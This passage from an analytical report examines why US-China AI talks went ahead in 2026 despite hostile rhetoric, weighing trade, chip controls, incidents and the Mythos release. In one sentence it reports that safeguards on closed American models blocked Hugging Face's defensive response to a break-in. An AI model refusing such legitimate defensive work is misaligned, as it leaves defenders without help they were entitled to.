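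This is the most informative sequence in the record because the speech came between a specific proposal and its public acceptance. Beijing could have cited the speech to refuse or delay, but did neither. However, the working-level teams had continued meeting on Monday, and the Chinese negotiators may have agreed privately before Trump spoke.

#### Whether Trump contradicted his officials

Trump objected to international control of AI. That objection doesn't apply to the incident channel, which is a phone line between two governments and doesn't control anything. Reports differ on his key phrase. It is "globalist scheme" in Borenstein and Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), but "global scheme" in Griffing's *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech* (2026). Neither wording describes the channel. In the same passage, Trump said of AI that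 "we have to be careful".

His post on the morning of the summit is harder to reconcile with Bessent's proposal. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed with him, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Department of Justice mostly prosecutes people after they have broken a law. On this view, the government needs no new safety rules because it can already punish companies that do harm.

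An incident channel can exist without new rules, but it relies on companies to report their own accidents, and a company that has just lost control of a model has good reasons not to. Trump could therefore refuse guardrails and still announce the channel, but his refusal may make it harder to use. That would be a case of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which domestic obstacles keep a government from carrying out an agreement, except that the obstacle would be the president's own policy.

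#### Whether the refusals gave cover

Trump may have attacked global rules to protect himself from people who would call any deal with Beijing weak. Those critics included China hawks in his own administration, who worked to undercut the case for closer ties before the May summit, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*. Survey experiments also suggest that voters forgive conciliation more easily when it comes from a hawk.

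The timing gives this explanation little support. Trump was already calling fears of AI a hoax earlier in September (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). He said much the same before and after Bessent made the proposal, so this looks more like a settled opinion than a tactic for selling a particular deal. The channel may not have needed political cover anyway, since it required no concession that a critic could easily attack. Better evidence for the explanation would be a hawkish senator who opposed talks with China and then accepted the channel because he trusted Trump to be tough.

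Bessent's own remarks come closer to providing political cover for the talks. In May 2026, he said that talks with China were possible because the United States was ahead, which made the US lead in the AI race a reason to negotiate. He tends to pair support for talks with warnings about China. On 10 November, he told an audience in New York that the dialogue would guard against shared risks, but also that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, The Straits Times reported. Ten days later, he praised the military understanding and said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne.

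A researcher labeling these remarks hostile or friendly would have to ignore half of each. Using them to argue for talks is also risky. If Americans should negotiate because they are ahead, they have a reason to stop if China catches up, and Americans who told Pew that China was more advanced outnumbered those who said the United States was by three to one. A Chinese official might conclude that Beijing would get better terms by catching up before it negotiates.

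#### Disagreement inside the administration

Trump and Bessent may also want different things. Bessent has acknowledged differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played them down and said everyone was following Trump's instructions. If Trump cares a lot about regulation at home and little about a phone line to Beijing, he might let Bessent arrange one.

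Before the May summit, the State and Treasury Departments imposed sanctions on Chinese companies, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Bessent runs the Treasury, so the same department was punishing Chinese companies and preparing closer ties. If Chinese officials thought that hawks were trying to spoil the summit, they had a reason to discount the hostile acts and watch what Trump did. That would complicate the theory of reassurance, in which a government signals its intentions.

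#### What each side reported about the other

Xinhua's short report on the UN speech included Trump's rejection of international regulation, but also his promise to lead in AI safely and responsibly, and it criticized neither. If Beijing had wanted to treat the speech as a provocation, its news agency would probably have covered it differently. But Beijing may have held back because Xi was about to arrive in Washington, so the report is poor evidence of what Chinese officials privately thought.

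Two days later, Xi told Trump that the countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese readout that Stan quotes. This frames the two countries as partners, but it also sounds like a complaint about chip controls.

The friendliest words about AI attributed to Trump come from the same readout, in which he says that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had not published its own account of the conversation by the next morning. In November, Bessent attributed a cooperative position on military AI to Xi, and the Chinese account left it out. Each government had an interest in making the other's leader sound committed, so researchers should be careful about using either government's account as evidence of what the other's leader said.

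### The delayed order on AI oversight

In May 2026, the US government delayed an order on AI oversight, reportedly in part because of the argument that oversight could make America lose its lead over China. Of the events on record, this one comes closest to showing that race framing affects policy through the deregulation route, in which people use rivalry with China to argue against safety rules at home.

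The argument about China reportedly helped to cause the delay, but objections from companies, disagreements between departments and routine disputes over drafting may also have contributed. China is a convenient reason to give in public because it sounds better than saying that an industry complained, so the argument's influence is easy to overstate. To measure that influence, a historian would want to know who opposed the order before anyone mentioned China, and whether anyone changed their mind afterwards.

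Trump seems to find the argument persuasive. In September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. He therefore used the race with China as a reason against rules at home while agreeing to a channel with China.

The talks with China went ahead despite the delay, with the Beijing summit that same month and the dialogue in September. But the delay may have limited what American negotiators could offer. Bessent expects an exchange on testing, for example, and American officials have less to share if their own government hasn't decided what companies must test for. They would also find it hard to ask Beijing for requirements that Washington had put off at home.

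### Other explanations for the 2026 talks

By September 2026, each government had several reasons, unrelated to speeches, to hold talks on AI. These reasons explain different parts of what happened.

#### Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face

The limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have made the White House more interested in oversight, and the timing fits with AI returning to the leaders' agenda in May. But the delayed order shows that this interest was limited, and there is less evidence that Mythos changed officials' views in Beijing.

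The July break-in better explains the content of the September agreement, since an incident channel is an obvious response to an incident. According to a Nikkei report from that month, which Stanciuc cites, US negotiators planned to bring up cyberattacks directed by AI and the ways people might misuse AI agents. They also wanted laboratories in both countries to tell each other about threats. The break-in also involved China more directly than it first seemed. The head of Hugging Face told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defence, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

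The break-in may have changed the subject of the talks, but it is a weaker explanation for why they were planned at all. The May summit had already produced promises of new channels, and Reuters reported plans for an AI dialogue on 21 July, so officials had probably started planning before they had much time to react to the attack.

#### The trade truce

The truce explains who met and when. Bessent and He Lifeng were already negotiating over tariffs, and when they met in New York, both the truce and China's suspension of its rare earth controls were due to expire on 10 November. Axios wrote in May that Trump didn't want an economic shock in an election year, after Chinese limits on rare earths had done so much damage in 2025, and that Xi probably thought stability would help China with its own priorities, including high technology.

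Hostile words may have done so little harm in 2026 because both governments had strong reasons to stay on good terms and so ignored them. If so, the same words might do much more damage in a year when neither side needs a truce.

The truce doesn't explain why AI was on the agenda, since Trump and Xi also had a truce to protect after Busan in 2025 and produced no AI agreement. Most plausibly, the truce gave officials a reason to keep meeting, and events in AI gave them something to discuss. If so, speeches were not a major reason for the AI discussions.

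Trade may also have kept AI agreements small. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both governments might start with an easy issue to show results and build trust. The incident channel could be another easy issue. CBS News reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

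#### Chip controls

The effects of chip controls are the hardest to separate from those of public statements, because the US government issues both, often within weeks of each other. If Chinese officials became less cooperative after a month of speeches about an AI race and new export controls, nobody could tell from the dates alone which had caused the change.

The Washington and Shenzhen summits allow a slightly better comparison, because the presidents said nearly the same things at both. In September, Trump rejected global control of AI and Xi wanted the technology under human control. In November, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control. The first summit produced two AI commitments that both governments published, and the second produced none. The public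 statements are therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

The November chip restrictions might explain why Beijing left a military understanding out of its readout. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including those in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. If Beijing was annoyed, the omission would have been an easy way to show it.

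But the two summits differed in other ways. Xi's visit to Washington lasted three days, and the leaders talked about AI during a 90-minute meeting in the Oval Office. In Shenzhen, they met for an hour on the sidelines of a larger gathering. Their last agreement was only eight weeks old, so officials had less time to prepare and less need for a new result. Xi's welcome at the airport doesn't suggest much anger either.

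The restrictions also had a cause unrelated to AI safety. They came during a scandal over reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a woman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese agent. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. Chinese officials could have interpreted new chip limits that week as a response to the scandal, a step in the AI race, or both.

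It is also unclear how much Beijing wants the chips on offer. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they were allowed to buy, because China was building its own. Both accounts could be accurate if Beijing mainly wants the best chips and the equipment to make them. In that case, concessions on second-tier chips would do little to reassure it, and tighter limits on the best chips would do more harm than any speech.

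#### How well each explanation fits

| Explanation | What it explains well | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Mythos | Why AI returned to the agenda in spring 2026 | Why the US delayed its own order on oversight |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Why the September agreement was about incidents | Why planning for talks seems to have started earlier |
| Trade truce | Who met, when they met, and why harsh words did little harm | Why AI was on the agenda in 2026 but produced no agreement in 2025 |
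| Chip controls | Why Shenzhen may have produced less than Washington | Why talks went ahead after tighter controls in 2023 |
| Warmer language about Xi | Why summits became more frequent after Busan | Whether the warmth caused the truce or followed from it |
| Race language about AI | Possibly why the US delayed its order | Why talks resumed while the language stayed the same |

### What eight meetings can show

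Several meetings went ahead after hostile statements, and at least two of them, in Woodside and Washington, led to agreements on AI. So hostile language doesn't always prevent talks or modest agreements between the two governments. Friendly language isn't always enough to secure a commitment, since none was published after Xi's warm remarks in Shenzhen.

It is much harder to tell whether hostile language makes agreements less likely. Some American official said something competitive about China before nearly every meeting, so there are almost no meetings without such language to compare with the rest.

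Eight meetings are also too few to show whether hostile language affects the outcome. Three of them (Woodside, Lima and Washington) produced an AI commitment that both governments published. Suppose hostile language has a large effect, lowering each meeting's chance of producing such a commitment from 50% to 30%. If the meetings were independent, exactly three successes in eight would occur about 22% of the time at a 50% chance and about 25% of the time at a 30% chance. The result is almost equally likely either way, so it is practically no evidence for either chance over the other.

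The meetings also weren't independent, so they probably provide about as much information as three or four separate cases. Five took place under one American president, three fell within nine weeks, and the New York session was mainly preparation for the one in Washington. Xi led China throughout, so the record can't show how another Chinese leader would have reacted to the same speeches.

All the agreements were also easy ones. Neither government has proposed a limit on AI development in the talks, so there is no case that shows how a hostile speech would affect such a proposal.

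Events over the next few months could help distinguish between some of the explanations. The trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and the midterm elections, which gave Trump a reason to avoid an economic shock, are over. If the truce lapses and the two governments still hold AI meetings, fear of AI incidents will look like a stronger reason for talking than trade. If the meetings end with the truce and American leaders have not changed how they describe the race, it will be hard to attribute the end of the meetings to rhetoric.
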